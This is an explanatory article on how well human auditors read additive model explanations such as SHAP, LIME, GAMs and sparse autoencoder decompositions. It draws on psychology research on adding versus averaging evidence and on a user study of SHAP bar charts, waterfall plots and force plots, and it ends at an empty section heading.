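# Can human auditors reason correctly about explanations that add up many features?

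## What is an additive explanation, and what does reading one correctly involve?

An additive explanation presents a model's output as a baseline plus a sum of separate feature contributions. A feature is usually one item of information that goes into the model. Machine-learning models often involve too much arithmetic for a person to follow, so explanation tools give a short sum instead. Contributions such as one amount for an applicant's income and another for an old debt are added to the baseline to reach the model's prediction. Researchers who study language models use the same kind of sum, with patterns inside the network as the features.

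Auditors particularly need to read additive explanations correctly because their job is to find out what a model will do and whether that is acceptable. Testing whether these explanations help them requires experiments with a standard of correct reading to measure people against.

Suppose a hospital's model scores patients on their risk of being readmitted within a month, and the average patient scores 20 points. For one patient, the explanation lists age at +12, earlier admissions at +6, blood pressure at -8 and support at home at -3. The patient's score is therefore 20 + 12 + 6 - 8 - 3 = 27. The 20 is the baseline, the value the sum starts from, which is usually the model's average prediction. Each of the other numbers is a contribution, the signed amount that an explanation assigns to one feature in one case. Software often draws the sum as a waterfall plot. *A comparative analysis of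 machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) describes each bar as starting where the previous bar stopped, so the chain runs from the average prediction to the prediction for this case.

The general form comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who found that six existing explanation methods shared it:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z_i$$

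Here φ₀ is the baseline, φᵢ is the contribution of feature i, M is the number of features, and zᵢ is 1 when feature i is present and 0 when it is missing. When every feature is present, the sum should equal the model's actual output, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. This property covers only that case. It does not guarantee that setting one zᵢ to 0 gives the output the model would produce without that feature, and much misreading comes from assuming that it does.

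### Coefficients and contributions

A coefficient is the amount by which a linear model's output changes when a feature rises by one unit, and it is the same in every case. Suppose the hospital's model is linear and adds 0.6 points for each year of age, and the patients' average age is 50. A patient of 70 is 20 years above the average, so the contribution of age is 20 times 0.6, or +12. A patient of 40 gets -6. A patient of 50 gets zero, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model ignores age, because the coefficient is 0.6 for all three patients.

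For linear models with independent features, Lundberg and Lee calculate a feature's contribution as its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) derives the same result. So one more year of age adds 0.6 points, but a reader can't work that out from the +12 without also knowing the patient's age and the average age.

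People can also confuse the baseline, which is the model's average output, with the intercept, which is a linear model's output when every feature equals zero. In the hospital's model, the intercept would be the output for a newborn with a blood pressure of zero. The two numbers usually differ, but modellers can make them equal by centring each feature's effect so that it averages zero over the population. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) explains that they can do this because moving a constant from one term of the sum to another doesn't change any prediction.

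### Where the sums come from

A linear model multiplies each feature by its coefficient and adds the results to the intercept, so the model is its own explanation. In *ML interpretability*, a philosopher's study of why some models are easy to read, Räz (2024) distinguishes linear models by the fact that the same change in an input produces the same change in the output everywhere. Someone who learns how the model behaves around one patient therefore knows how it behaves around every patient.

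Like a linear model, a generalized additive model (GAM) adds up one term per feature, but each term can follow a curve instead of a straight line. Risk might climb steeply with age after 60, for example, and hardly at all before. In *InterpretML*, Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) compare each curve to a lookup table: the model looks up the term for the patient's value of each feature, then adds up the terms. Räz notes that, as in a linear model, the effect of changing one feature does not depend on the values of the others. When it does depend on them, the features interact, and their separate effects do not add up to their combined effect. Some GAMs include terms for pairs of features to account for such interactions.

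Most complex models are not sums, so a separate method has to build an additive explanation. LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), explains one prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour near that case. It makes altered copies of the case, such as a document with some words deleted, and runs the complex model on each copy. It then fits the linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. In the paper's example of a flu diagnosis, sneezing and headache count for flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that an explanation that is faithful near one case may not be faithful elsewhere. If the model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

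SHAP divides a prediction among input features using Shapley values from game theory, where they split a team's winnings among its players. The method reveals the features one at a time, in every possible order, and records how far the model's expected output moves as each becomes known. A feature's contribution is the average of its movements over all the orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

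N is the set of all M features, S is any group of them that leaves out i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The bracket is the change in expected output when i joins S. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order. Lundberg and Lee proved that, once v is fixed, only this formula satisfies local accuracy and two other conditions: a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature never loses credit when a change to the model increases its effect. The choice of v is separate. One can fill in the unknown features from the whole data set or only from cases that share the known values, and Sarpong and Commey point out that the two methods agree in general only if the features are independent.

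The terms of a sum can also be concepts. A model might score a photograph of a bird for wing colour and beak shape, then predict the species from a weighted sum of those scores. A reader can interpret this linear combination of concepts like any other linear model, but also has to trust that the score labelled "beak shape" measures beak shape.

In a language model, an additive explanation describes an activation, the long list of numbers the network produces at some point in its calculation. An internal feature is a direction in those activations that researchers take to represent a concept, unlike an input feature such as income. Networks seem to hold more internal features than they have neurons by storing them as overlapping directions that add together, which is called superposition. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) writes this as an equation in which an activation equals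 a weighted sum of a great many directions, with nearly all the weights at zero.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a sum of a few internal features drawn from a large dictionary. An early demonstration, Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, broke a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. Its sums start from a fixed list of numbers and add each active feature's direction, multiplied by how strongly the feature is active. On average fewer than 300 features were active on a given token (a word or part of one), and the sums accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, so a sizeable part of the network's state may lie outside them. Some researchers, including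 Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) in *PolySAE*, also doubt that internal features simply add.

### Five reading tasks

A person might try to do five things with any of these sums: rank the features, read their signs, add up their contributions, answer a what-if question, and predict a new case.

**Ranking** means ordering the features by the size of their contributions. In the hospital example, age comes first at 12 points, then blood pressure at 8, earlier admissions at 6 and support at home at 3. This order shows how much of the difference between this patient's score and the average patient's is credited to each feature, not how heavily the model uses each feature in general. Even the credit can be misleading. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that for some functions, a feature irrelevant to the prediction gets a nonzero Shapley value while a relevant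 one gets zero. Kumar and colleagues describe a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. SHAP gives every feature an equal share, even if one value is far larger than the rest.

**Reading a sign** means saying whether a feature moved this prediction above or below the baseline. A positive sign doesn't imply that more of the feature would raise the output. Kumar and colleagues show this with a single feature x, which has mean 0 and variance 1, and a score of 2 - (x - 1)². A person with x = 1 scores 2 and the average score is 0, so the contribution of x is +2. But 2 is the highest possible score, so raising x would lower that person's score.

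**Adding** is the task that these explanations suit best, but the total can still mislead in two ways. A LIME explanation comes from a fitted approximation, so its total can differ from the model's output. The total may also be in units that the reader does not expect. Many models that answer yes-or-no questions add up log-odds, which are then converted to a probability, and contributions of equal size can change that probability by different amounts. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, works through the example of a Titanic passenger, using a GAM whose terms are pairs of features. The contributions -0.010, 0.005, -2.012 and 0.097 add up to about -1.92, which is roughly a 13 per cent chance of survival. Another +1 would raise that chance to about 28 per cent, while the same +1 would raise an even chance from 50 to 73 per cent.

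**A what-if question** asks what the output would be if something about the case changed, such as what the hospital's patient would score without the earlier admissions. **Predicting a new case** means working out the output for someone whose explanation the reader has not seen. Both tasks require knowing how the model behaves on cases other than the one in the chart, which a chart of contributions may not show at all. Subtracting the 6 points for earlier admissions from the patient's 27 may therefore give the wrong answer, though readers in experiments do subtract in this way.

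### One explanation, two models

Suppose fever and cough are independent symptoms, each present in half of all patients. Model A outputs 80 if a patient has both and 0 otherwise. Model B starts at -40 and adds 60 for each symptom the patient has.

| Patient | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 80 | 80 |
| Fever only | 0 | 20 |
| Cough only | 0 | 20 |
| Neither | 0 | -40 |

The four kinds of patient are equally common, so both models average 20, and that is the baseline for each.

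When SHAP explains Model A's output for a patient with both symptoms, it can reveal either symptom first. Revealing the fever first raises the expected output by 20, from 20 to 40, because half of the patients with fever also have a cough. Revealing the cough then raises it by 40, from 40 to 80. In the other order, the cough gets 20 and the fever gets 40. Averaged over the two orders, each symptom contributes +30.

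Model B is simpler because each symptom raises the expected output by 30 in either order, the first from 20 to 50 and the second from 50 to 80. The rule for linear models also gives 30, which is the coefficient of 60 times the difference between 1 (present) and the average of 0.5. The explanations for the two models are identical, with a baseline of 20, +30 for fever, +30 for cough and a prediction of 80.

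Without the fever, Model A outputs 0 and Model B outputs 20. A reader who subtracts 30 from 80 would expect 50, which is wrong for both models.

In Model B, the 50 is the average output for patients with a cough when nobody knows whether they have a fever, halfway between 80 and 20. But no patient scores 50, and not knowing whether a patient has a fever is different from knowing that the patient has none. In Model A, the 50 isn't even the average for patients with a cough, which is 40. Choosing a different baseline would not make the subtraction valid in general. Kumar and colleagues note that even if the comparison is with one particular other person, the effect of switching a single input to that person's value is only one of the quantities that SHAP averages. They also observe that an average prediction may be one that no actual case receives. In Model A, for example, the baseline is 20,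 but every patient scores either 0 or 80.

Model A comes from Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*. They showed it to 34 people recruited online without regard to machine-learning expertise, presented it as a measure of disease risk, and asked them to divide the 60 points between fever and cough. Most often, people split the points equally, as SHAP does, which is evidence that they find the division natural. The study did not ask them to work out from the division what happens when the fever goes, so it provides no evidence that they can.

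With more information, a reader could tell the models apart. For a patient with only a cough, SHAP breaks Model A's output into 20 - 30 for the missing fever + 10 for the cough, which makes 0. It breaks Model B's output into 20 - 30 + 30, which makes 20. The cough adds 30 for every coughing patient in Model B, but in Model A the amount depends on whether the patient has a fever. A reader could notice this by comparing the two patients' charts. Lundberg and colleagues also developed SHAP interaction values, which report joint effects separately. For the patient with both symptoms, these divide Model A's 60 points into 20 for fever, 20 for cough and 20 for the pair. In Model B, the pair's value is 0.

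A straight-line fit like LIME's would also distinguish the two models. With all four kinds of patient weighted equally (LIME would give more weight to the nearer ones), the fit to Model B is -40 + 60 + 60, which is exact. The fit to Model A is -20 + 40 + 40, which totals 60 for a patient whose real score is 80. This mismatch is a useful warning if the reader notices it.

### What each kind of sum allows

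How far a reader can go depends on whether the explanation includes the model's rule or only its result for one case.

| Kind of sum | Rank | Read signs | Add | What if? | New case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model with its coefficients | Yes, by contribution | Yes | Exact | Yes | Yes |
| GAM with its curves | Yes, by contribution | Yes | Exact, sometimes in log-odds | Yes, from the curve | Yes |
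| LIME | Near this case | Near this case | Approximate | Roughly, for small changes where the fit is good | Only if very similar |
| SHAP for one case | As credit for this case | Above or below baseline | Exact | No | No |
| Linear combination of concepts | Yes, by contribution | Yes | Exact, if the model computes its output this way | For a change in a concept score | Only with the new concept scores |
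| SAE | By strength of activity | No, activity is never negative | Approximates the internal state | Not for the output | No |

The GAM row applies only to a reader who has the curves. Someone who sees only the bars for one patient knows one point on each curve and is little better off than a reader of SHAP. If the GAM includes terms for pairs of features, the reader needs those as well. The problem with a concept sum is different, because altering the photograph may change several concept scores at once and the sum does not show which ones.

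The terms of an SAE explanation add up to a state in the middle of the network, several steps before any output, so a feature can be strongly active but have little effect on the next word. To learn how a feature affects the model's behaviour, Templeton and colleagues ran separate experiments in which they changed the feature's activation and observed the effect on the output.

Researchers have two standard tests for the tasks that go beyond the case shown. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, a person sees the output for one input and predicts how a change to that input would affect it. On either test, a wrong answer can result from the reader misusing the explanation or from the explanation lacking the necessary information. For example, someone who has only the SHAP chart for the patient with fever and cough can only guess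 the output without the fever, because the chart is consistent with both a model whose output drops to 0 and one whose output drops to 20.

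## Do people add when they combine many pieces of evidence?

To read an additive explanation, a person has to combine several signed numbers into one judgment. Psychologists have studied how people combine evidence since the 1950s, and they call each piece of evidence a cue. Their findings seem to conflict. A weighted sum usually describes people's judgments well when they learn to predict an outcome from several cues, but their judgments often behave more like an average when they form an impression of a job applicant or a product. An auditor who averages the contributions in a chart will misread it even if every number is correct.

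### Learning to judge from several cues

In a multiple-cue learning experiment, a participant sees a case with a few cues, predicts an outcome, learns the right answer and moves on to the next case. The cases could be the hospital's patients, with age and blood pressure as cues. Researchers often analyse the predictions with the lens model, a framework from the psychologist Egon Brunswik that Kenneth Hammond and others put into statistical form in 1964.

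The lens model compares two linear regressions on the same cues. One predicts the true outcomes, and its weights show how much each cue matters in the task. The other predicts the participant's judgments, and its weights show how much each cue influenced that person. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, use this equation to connect the two:

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{(1-R_e^2)(1-R_s^2)}$$

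Here rₐ is achievement, the correlation between the judgments and the true outcomes. G is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions, which is high when the participant weights the cues as the task does. Rₑ measures how well the first regression predicts the outcomes. Rₛ measures how well the second predicts the judgments, and so how consistently the participant applies the same weights. C is the correlation between the parts of the outcomes and judgments that the regressions fail to predict. It can be above zero if the participant picks up on a curve, an interaction or a cue that the researchers left out. When C is zero, achievement is the product of the other three terms. For example, a participant with perfect weights would then reach an achievement of 0.64 if Rₑ and Rₛ were both 0.8.

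Karelaia and Hogarth collected results from 78 papers, covering 259 task settings and almost 320,000 judgments. Average achievement was 0.55, with matching at 0.81, consistency at 0.80 and predictability at 0.79. Matching averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 settings from 86 papers and also reports fairly high achievement. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that earlier reviews did not properly correct for measurement error and similar problems, which may have biased their estimates and their conclusions about which task features matter.

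One result suggests that people lose accuracy when they combine cues, even when they have a fair idea of the weights. A regression fitted to a participant's own judgments uses that participant's weights, but applies them the same way every time. On average, it would have predicted the outcomes better than the participant did, with a correlation of 0.64 against 0.55.

A reader of an additive explanation does not have to learn any weights, because the software has already turned them into contributions. We can therefore infer little from the matching figures about how well people read charts, but readers could still be inconsistent. Karelaia and Hogarth also found that people learned best when researchers told them about the true relations in the task, such as its weights, which is the kind of information that a linear model's coefficients provide. They found no evidence that people benefited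 from hearing the right answer after each case, or from seeing the weights that their own judgments implied.

### Adding as the default

A weighted sum can fit someone's judgments even if the person reached them in another way, such as by remembering similar cases. In *The Additive Judge*, Karlsson, Juslin and Olsson (2003) designed a task to distinguish adding from remembering. They asked 80 students to judge how poisonous fictitious bugs were. The bugs differed in four ways, such as having long or short legs and a spotted or plain back. For one group of students, the four cues added 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to a starting toxicity of 50. For the other group, the cues multiplied one another's effects. The weakest cue made almost no difference to a bug with none of the other three, but it raised the toxicity of a bug with all three from 59 points to almost 73.

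In training, the students judged 11 of the 16 possible bugs 20 times each, with feedback. They then judged all 16 without feedback. The five new bugs included the one with all four cues, which was more poisonous than any bug in training. A student in the additive group who had learned how much each of the four cues adds could add them up and reach 60. A student who relied on memory would compare the new bug with similar ones and give a weighted average of their toxicities, which cannot exceed the highest of them.

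In the additive group, judgments rose in a straight line with the true toxicity, and the students judged new bugs much as they judged old ones. The typical error in the multiplicative group was about twice as large, at 5.30 points compared with 2.55, and the students rated the most poisonous bug below the one with a true toxicity of 59. They had apparently remembered examples and had no rule for judging bugs beyond those.

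*Exemplar-based inference in multi-attribute decision making* (Karlsson, Juslin and Olsson, 2008) reviews two later experiments with the same pair of tasks. In the first, an additive model accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in judgments on the additive task, and a model of remembered examples accounted for 89 per cent. On the multiplicative task, the additive model accounted for 46 per cent and the model of remembered examples for 92 per cent. The second experiment varied the order of the training bugs. Changing only one cue at a time sped up learning in the additive task, where a learner can attribute the whole difference between two bugs to that cue, but slowed learning in the multiplicative task.

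The three psychologists call their theory Sigma, for summation. They propose that people consider evidence one piece at a time and adjust a running estimate after each piece, which suits addition. When adding works badly, people turn to remembered examples, but they do not always manage the switch. In another experiment in the review, students judged the toxicity of bugs, which was highest when the cues added up to a middling total. The students saw the same 11 bugs 20 times each, so they could have done well by remembering them. Even in a version meant to make the pattern easier to see, only 60 per cent of the students gave judgments that correlated significantly with the right answers for bugs they already knew. Karlsson and colleagues think that people try out strategies deliberately, starting by looking for a separate effect of each cue, and learn little about other strategies until they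 give that one up. An auditor who learns about a model from its outputs might likewise keep looking for the separate effect of each feature when the model depends on interactions.

People who judge from remembered examples may be unable to say how much each cue counted, because this kind of knowledge is hard to put into words. Researchers can fit a regression to their judgments to estimate weights, but these only summarise the judgments. An auditor's account of which features mattered may therefore be a poor guide to how the auditor combined them.

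Two further results suggest that the format of a problem affects how much people rely on adding. In two experiments, Collsiöö, Juslin and colleagues (*Unpacking cognitive processes in additive and non-additive multiple-cue tasks*) found that people relied more on adding when they saw cues as numbers rather than words. Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015) found that the additive shortcuts people tend to use on some problems were surprisingly accurate, but that people combined the information correctly and consistently only when the problem had an additive framing. Both results are encouraging for additive explanations, which present numbers to be added.

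### How much people can hold in mind

*The Magical Mystery Four* puts the central capacity of working memory, which holds information while a person uses it, at three to five meaningful items for young adults. The hospital patient's baseline and four contributions would already fill it. But a reader who adds the numbers one at a time needs only the latest total and the next number on the page. Starting from 20, the total goes to 32, 38, 30 and finally 27.

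Interactions are much harder because they do not break up into steps like this. Support at home might lower the risk more for older patients than for younger ones, which is a two-way interaction. If that pattern held only for patients with earlier admissions, the interaction would be three-way, and if it also depended on blood pressure, four-way. In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) asked people to interpret graphs of such interactions. Accuracy and speed dropped significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and performance on a five-way interaction was at chance. Announcing the study, the University of Queensland (2005) reported that confidence also fell and warned that overloaded workers may simplify a task by leaving out some of its aspects.

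Adding up contributions is one such simplification if the model contains interactions. But overload does not always make people simplify. *Information Integration in Multiple-Cue Judgments*, by Brehmer and Slovic, reports three experiments in which people who had to combine several cues did not start to treat curved relations as straight lines.

### Averaging and dilution

*Averaging Rules and Adjustment Processes* ranks averaging as one of the two best-supported findings in research on human judgment. The best-known account is a model by the psychologist Norman Anderson. Waldmann (2007), in *Combining Versus Analyzing Multiple Causes*, gives a version for two causes, which extends to any number of cues:

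$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

R is the person's response, sᵢ is the value of cue i, and wᵢ is its weight. Because of the division, each cue reduces the relative weight of the others.

Suppose a chart shows one contribution of +40, and then a second of +5 is added. The sum rises from 40 to 45, but the average falls from 40 to 22.5. Even if the +40 gets three times the weight, the average still falls, to (3 × 40 + 5) / 4, or 31.25. A weighted average always lies between its smallest and largest values, so any new contribution below the current average lowers it.

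People do judge in this way. *The Presenter's Paradox* (Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz, 2012) describes seven studies in which mildly favourable information accompanied highly favourable information. People who evaluated the whole package thought less of it than they would have without the mild part. People who put packages together did not expect this and included everything favourable they had. Developers of explanation software also choose what to show, and may assume that adding one more small contribution can only make a chart more informative.

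Averaging does not describe every impression exactly. Birnbaum (1972), in *Morality Judgments*, asked people to rate pairs of bad deeds, such as pocketing a waitress's tip and poisoning a neighbour's dog. The ratings depended on how bad each deed was and also on how much the two differed in badness, so neither a sum nor an average with constant weights fitted them.

A related finding is the dilution effect, in which irrelevant information weakens the influence of relevant information. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley reported it in 1981 in research on how people predict someone's behaviour. Averaging would produce this effect, because adding a contribution of 0 to one of +40 leaves the sum at 40 but cuts the average to 20.

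Adding is also the correct way to combine independent evidence about a yes-or-no question, if the evidence is in log-odds. A clue that is four times as likely when a hypothesis is true as when it is false turns even odds into 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. A second clue that is equally likely either way multiplies the odds by 1, which adds 0 to the log-odds, so the probability should stay at 80 per cent. Someone who averaged the two clues' log-odds instead of adding them would get 2 to 1, or 67 per cent.

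Psychologists disagree about whether averaging causes the dilution effect. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue from two experiments that the extra details make the person seem less typical of a category. With more typical details, the effect can disappear or reverse. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes part of the effect to a rule of conversation, that people mention only what is relevant. Listeners who trust the rule try to use whatever they hear. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* questions whether people combine the evidence wrongly at all. In its experiment, participants saw simple perceptual stimuli and estimated likelihood ratios (how much more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another), so that the researchers could check each judgment separately.

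If dilution comes from typicality, a chart row such as "blood pressure: 0" should do little harm, because it does not make the patient an odd member of any category. If dilution comes from the rules of conversation, the row could do real harm, because a reader may assume that the software listed the feature for a reason.

### Counting for and against

A cruder shortcut is to count the cues on each side and ignore their size. Suppose a chart shows contributions of +40, -10, -10 and -10. They add up to +10, so the prediction is above the baseline. A reader who counts signs sees one positive contribution and three negative ones, and concludes that the prediction is below the baseline.

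| Rule | +40 alone | +40 and +5 | +40, -10, -10 and -10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 40 | 45 | +10 |
| Averaging, equal weights | 40 | 22.5 | +2.5 |
| Counting signs | 1 for | 2 for | 1 for, 3 against |
| Strongest cue only | 40 | 40 | 40 |

A test of whether people add needs more than one kind of item, because the two examples reveal different mistakes. Someone who averages goes wrong when the +5 appears but gets the right sign in the last column, because an equal-weight average is the sum divided by four. Someone who counts handles the +5 correctly but gets the last column wrong. Someone who looks only at the strongest cue gets the sign right in the last column but expects a prediction far above the baseline.

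The evidence that people count is less direct than the evidence that they average. Karelaia and Hogarth found that average achievement was 0.66 in tasks that gave every cue the same weight, 0.57 in tasks with unequal weights, and 0.51 in tasks where each weight was larger than the sum of all the smaller ones. They suggest that people expect tasks to be simple, and that equal weights happen to suit the strategies people use. But a person who weights cues equally may still take account of how large each cue's value is, rather than only counting signs.

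Equal weighting is often a sensible default for someone who does not know how much each cue matters. An additive explanation shows the reader how much each cue matters, at least for the case in the chart, so a reader who only counts the cues ignores that information.

### When people add and when they average

Waldmann points out that adding and averaging look the same when every case has the same number of cues. An equal-weight average of four cues is their sum divided by four, and a linear regression fits either one perfectly. Most multiple-cue learning tasks use a fixed set of cues. Every bug in the toxicity experiments has legs, a nose and a back, so an average of suitably scaled values could equal 60, just as a sum could. These experiments are good evidence that people give each cue a separate effect and struggle with interactions, but they cannot show that people add instead of averaging.

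Researchers have to change the number of cues to tell adding from averaging. In Waldmann's first experiment, 96 students learned that one coloured fluid raised an animal's heart rate to 3 on a scale from 0 to 12, and that another raised it to 7. They then predicted the heart rate of an animal that drank a mixture of both. Adding gives 10 and averaging gives 5. Some students read that the fluids were drugs of different strengths. Their mean prediction was 7.58, and adding was the most common strategy. Others saw the same numbers but read that the heart rate depended on how good the drugs tasted. Their mean prediction was 5.46, and averaging was the most common strategy.

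Waldmann attributes the difference to the kind of quantity people have in mind. Amounts, such as the volume of a liquid, add up when combined, while qualities, such as taste, colour and temperature, blend into something in between. Mentioning in the instructions that the taste or strength of the fluids came from a dissolved substance, measured in milligrams, was enough to raise the students' mean predictions to 6.63 for taste and 8.42 for strength.

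Students were also more likely to add when they inferred the effect of one part from the whole than when they predicted the whole from its parts. In a second experiment, 48 students learned the effect of one fluid, 3, and of the mixture, 5, and had to infer the effect of the other fluid. The answer is 2 if effects add and 7 if they average. The mean answers were 2.21 for strength and 3.71 for taste, and a majority of the students subtracted. The same students then predicted the effect of mixing the first fluid with a new one whose effect was 9. The mean in the taste group was 8.21, less than the effect of the new fluid alone, which suggests that many of them had switched to averaging. In a third experiment, where the heart rate depended on how much an animal liked some coloured shapes, about 90 per cent of the students who inferred a part from the whole treated the effects as additive, while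 most of those who predicted the whole averaged. The difference was smaller, but still present, when Waldmann replaced the numbers with marks on a blank line.

This result matters for the what-if questions that make additive explanations hard to use. An explanation shows a total and its parts, so a reader who asks what would happen without one part is in much the same position as Waldmann's students when they took a mixture apart. If people readily subtract even where they would otherwise average, they will probably subtract here too. In the fever and cough example, subtracting gave the wrong answer for both models.

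Other experiments confirm that people sometimes add and sometimes average. *Adding and Averaging Effects in Impression Formation* reports an experiment in which people rated economic status from sets of incomes. They gave higher ratings to sets with higher sums when the incomes belonged to one person or to the members of one family, and to sets with higher averages when the same incomes belonged to different members of a group. Both answers are reasonable, since a family can pool its money.

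Weaver and Garcia's *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information* reports four studies in which people averaged when they judged one package of information alone and added when they judged two side by side. In one of their examples, a CV lists a job at Goldman Sachs and another at the Railway Credit Union. The second job hurts the applicant when an employer sees that CV alone, but it counts as extra experience when the employer compares the CV with one that lists only Goldman Sachs.

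### From cues to contributions

Most of these tasks did not show people how much each piece of evidence contributed, so applying the results to AI explanations is an inference. Waldmann's students had to guess how unfamiliar causes would combine, and Waldmann notes that the task had no correct answer. The people who judged CVs and products were giving opinions, and averaging is a good way to form an opinion about quality. A chart of contributions, however, has a definite rule for combining them, and anyone who knows the rule and takes the time can apply it on paper.

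People do not always add when they work with numbers. The results of Collsiöö and colleagues suggest that numbers make adding more likely, but Waldmann also cites a 1976 experiment by Birnbaum in which people predicted one number from others and tended strongly to average. The two findings are compatible if the first is mainly about whether people treat cues as separate and the second is mainly about how they combine the separate effects. The incomes experiment is probably the closest to an additive explanation, because it gave people amounts in a common unit. In that experiment, the rule people chose depended on what the amounts stood for.

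Contributions are amounts, such as "+12 points", which should encourage auditors to add them. Verbal labels may work against this, because auditors who read that age is "strong evidence" of risk may think of strength as a quality and let weaker evidence dilute it. Looking at one chart at a time might also encourage averaging, if Weaver and Garcia's results extend to charts.

Software usually prints the final prediction, so a reader who averages the contributions can still get the total right. The risk of error is greater with subtotals that the software doesn't print. For example, an auditor might want to know how much age and earlier admissions together add to the hospital patient's score. Their contributions are +12 and +6, so the answer is +18. An auditor who intuitively averages them instead of adding could judge the pair weaker than age alone.

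## What do readers get wrong in charts of feature contributions?

SHAP results are usually shown in one of several common kinds of chart. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, tested three of them in two experiments with 546 participants in total. Participants sometimes had to work out a subtotal that an auditor might want, such as the combined effect of two features. They usually found the most important feature but got roughly half of the questions about signs and sums wrong.

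### Bar charts, waterfall plots and force plots

The researchers recruited people online who had at least a bachelor's degree. The participants read about a model that predicts house prices in Boston from 12 features, including the crime rate, the number of rooms and the tax rate. The model combined many decision trees, so its features could interact. Each person saw a chart explaining one house's predicted price and answered nine questions about it, then did the same for a second house using a different kind of chart.

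The three charts show the same contributions differently. A bar chart draws every contribution from a common zero line, so readers can compare lengths but have to do any adding themselves. A waterfall plot lays the bars end to end, from the baseline to the prediction. A force plot puts everything on one horizontal line, with the positive contributions to the left of the prediction and the negative ones to the right. For the hospital patient who scores 27, age and earlier admissions would fill the stretch from 9 to 27, and blood pressure and support at home would fill the stretch from 27 to 38. The baseline of 20 would be inside the first stretch.

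Two of the nine questions were about importance, such as which feature contributed most to the price. Four were about signs, such as which features had a positive or a negative impact. Three were about additivity, such as the combined effect of two features. The regression that Collaris and colleagues fitted to the answers in their first experiment, with 267 people, implies roughly these chances that a typical participant would answer correctly:

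| Chart | Importance | Sign | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | 87% | 44% | 49% |
| Waterfall plot | 88% | 47% | 56% |
| Force plot | 77% | 44% | 40% |

With all three charts, people found signs and sums far harder than importance. These differences were much larger than the differences between the charts.

Collaris and colleagues expected waterfall plots to help readers with addition, because designers draw them to show it. On the first chart people saw, waterfall plots and bar charts did not differ significantly on any kind of question. On the second chart, people did slightly better with waterfall plots on questions about signs and additivity, which the researchers attributed to learning. They suggest that the waterfall plot's extra detail may take readers as much effort as it saves.

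Another possible reason is that a waterfall plot shows only running totals. With the bars in order of size, the hospital patient's total goes from 20 to 32, then 24, 30 and 27. None of these numbers shows that age and earlier admissions together add 18, because blood pressure comes between them. A reader has to add the +12 and the +6, as with a bar chart.

In the first experiment, people did worse with force plots than with the other two charts, mainly on questions about importance and additivity. They also took longer to answer the importance questions and rated force plots as less informative. The gap appeared only when people used the force plot before any other chart, so unfamiliarity may have been part of the problem.

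A follow-up experiment with 279 new participants tested whether awkward design choices were to blame. SHAP's software draws waterfall plots to be read from bottom to top, and it puts positive contributions on the left of a force plot, although most charts put them on the right. The researchers reversed both choices, and the results hardly changed. The redesigned force plot no longer looked much worse than the other charts, but the evidence that the redesign helped was weak. Unlike the other two charts, force plots are also horizontal, which may explain some of the original gap. Collaris and colleagues recommend avoiding force plots and tentatively prefer bar charts because they are simpler. That preference is reasonable, but it rests on the lack of a clear benefit from waterfall plots rather than on evidence that bar charts work well.

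Differences between people had little effect on scores. Self-reported skill with charts made no reliable difference. In the two experiments combined, people who reported knowing more about AI found the charts more informative but scored slightly lower.

### How hard were the questions themselves?

Some of the low scores may be due to the questions rather than the charts. Each importance question had four options and one right answer, while several of the others asked people to select every answer that applied. Question 8, the most demanding, asked people to choose from all 12 features a minimal set that would put the price above a given amount. Collaris and colleagues think that many missed the word "minimal". When they rechecked the answers without that requirement, 52 per cent were correct, which is comparable to the results for the other additivity questions.

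Scores were also very low on question 6, which asked what would happen to the price if a feature increased. The researchers repeated their analysis without questions 6 and 8, the two most troublesome, and the main results did not change substantially. Questions about signs and sums therefore still seem to have been harder than questions about importance.

The wording of questions 5 and 8 is also a problem. Question 5 asked which features would increase the predicted price if the model did not consider them, and question 8 asked about the price if the model considered only certain features. The natural way to answer "correctly" is to subtract contributions from the prediction or add them to the baseline, but this inference works only for some models. SHAP contributions do not generally give the output for a smaller set of features, as Model A in the fever and cough example showed.

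Question 7 is the cleanest test of addition. It asked for the combined effect of two named features and offered four price ranges as answers. Readers only had to add two contributions, and the correct answer depends only on the chart.

### What happens if a feature rises?

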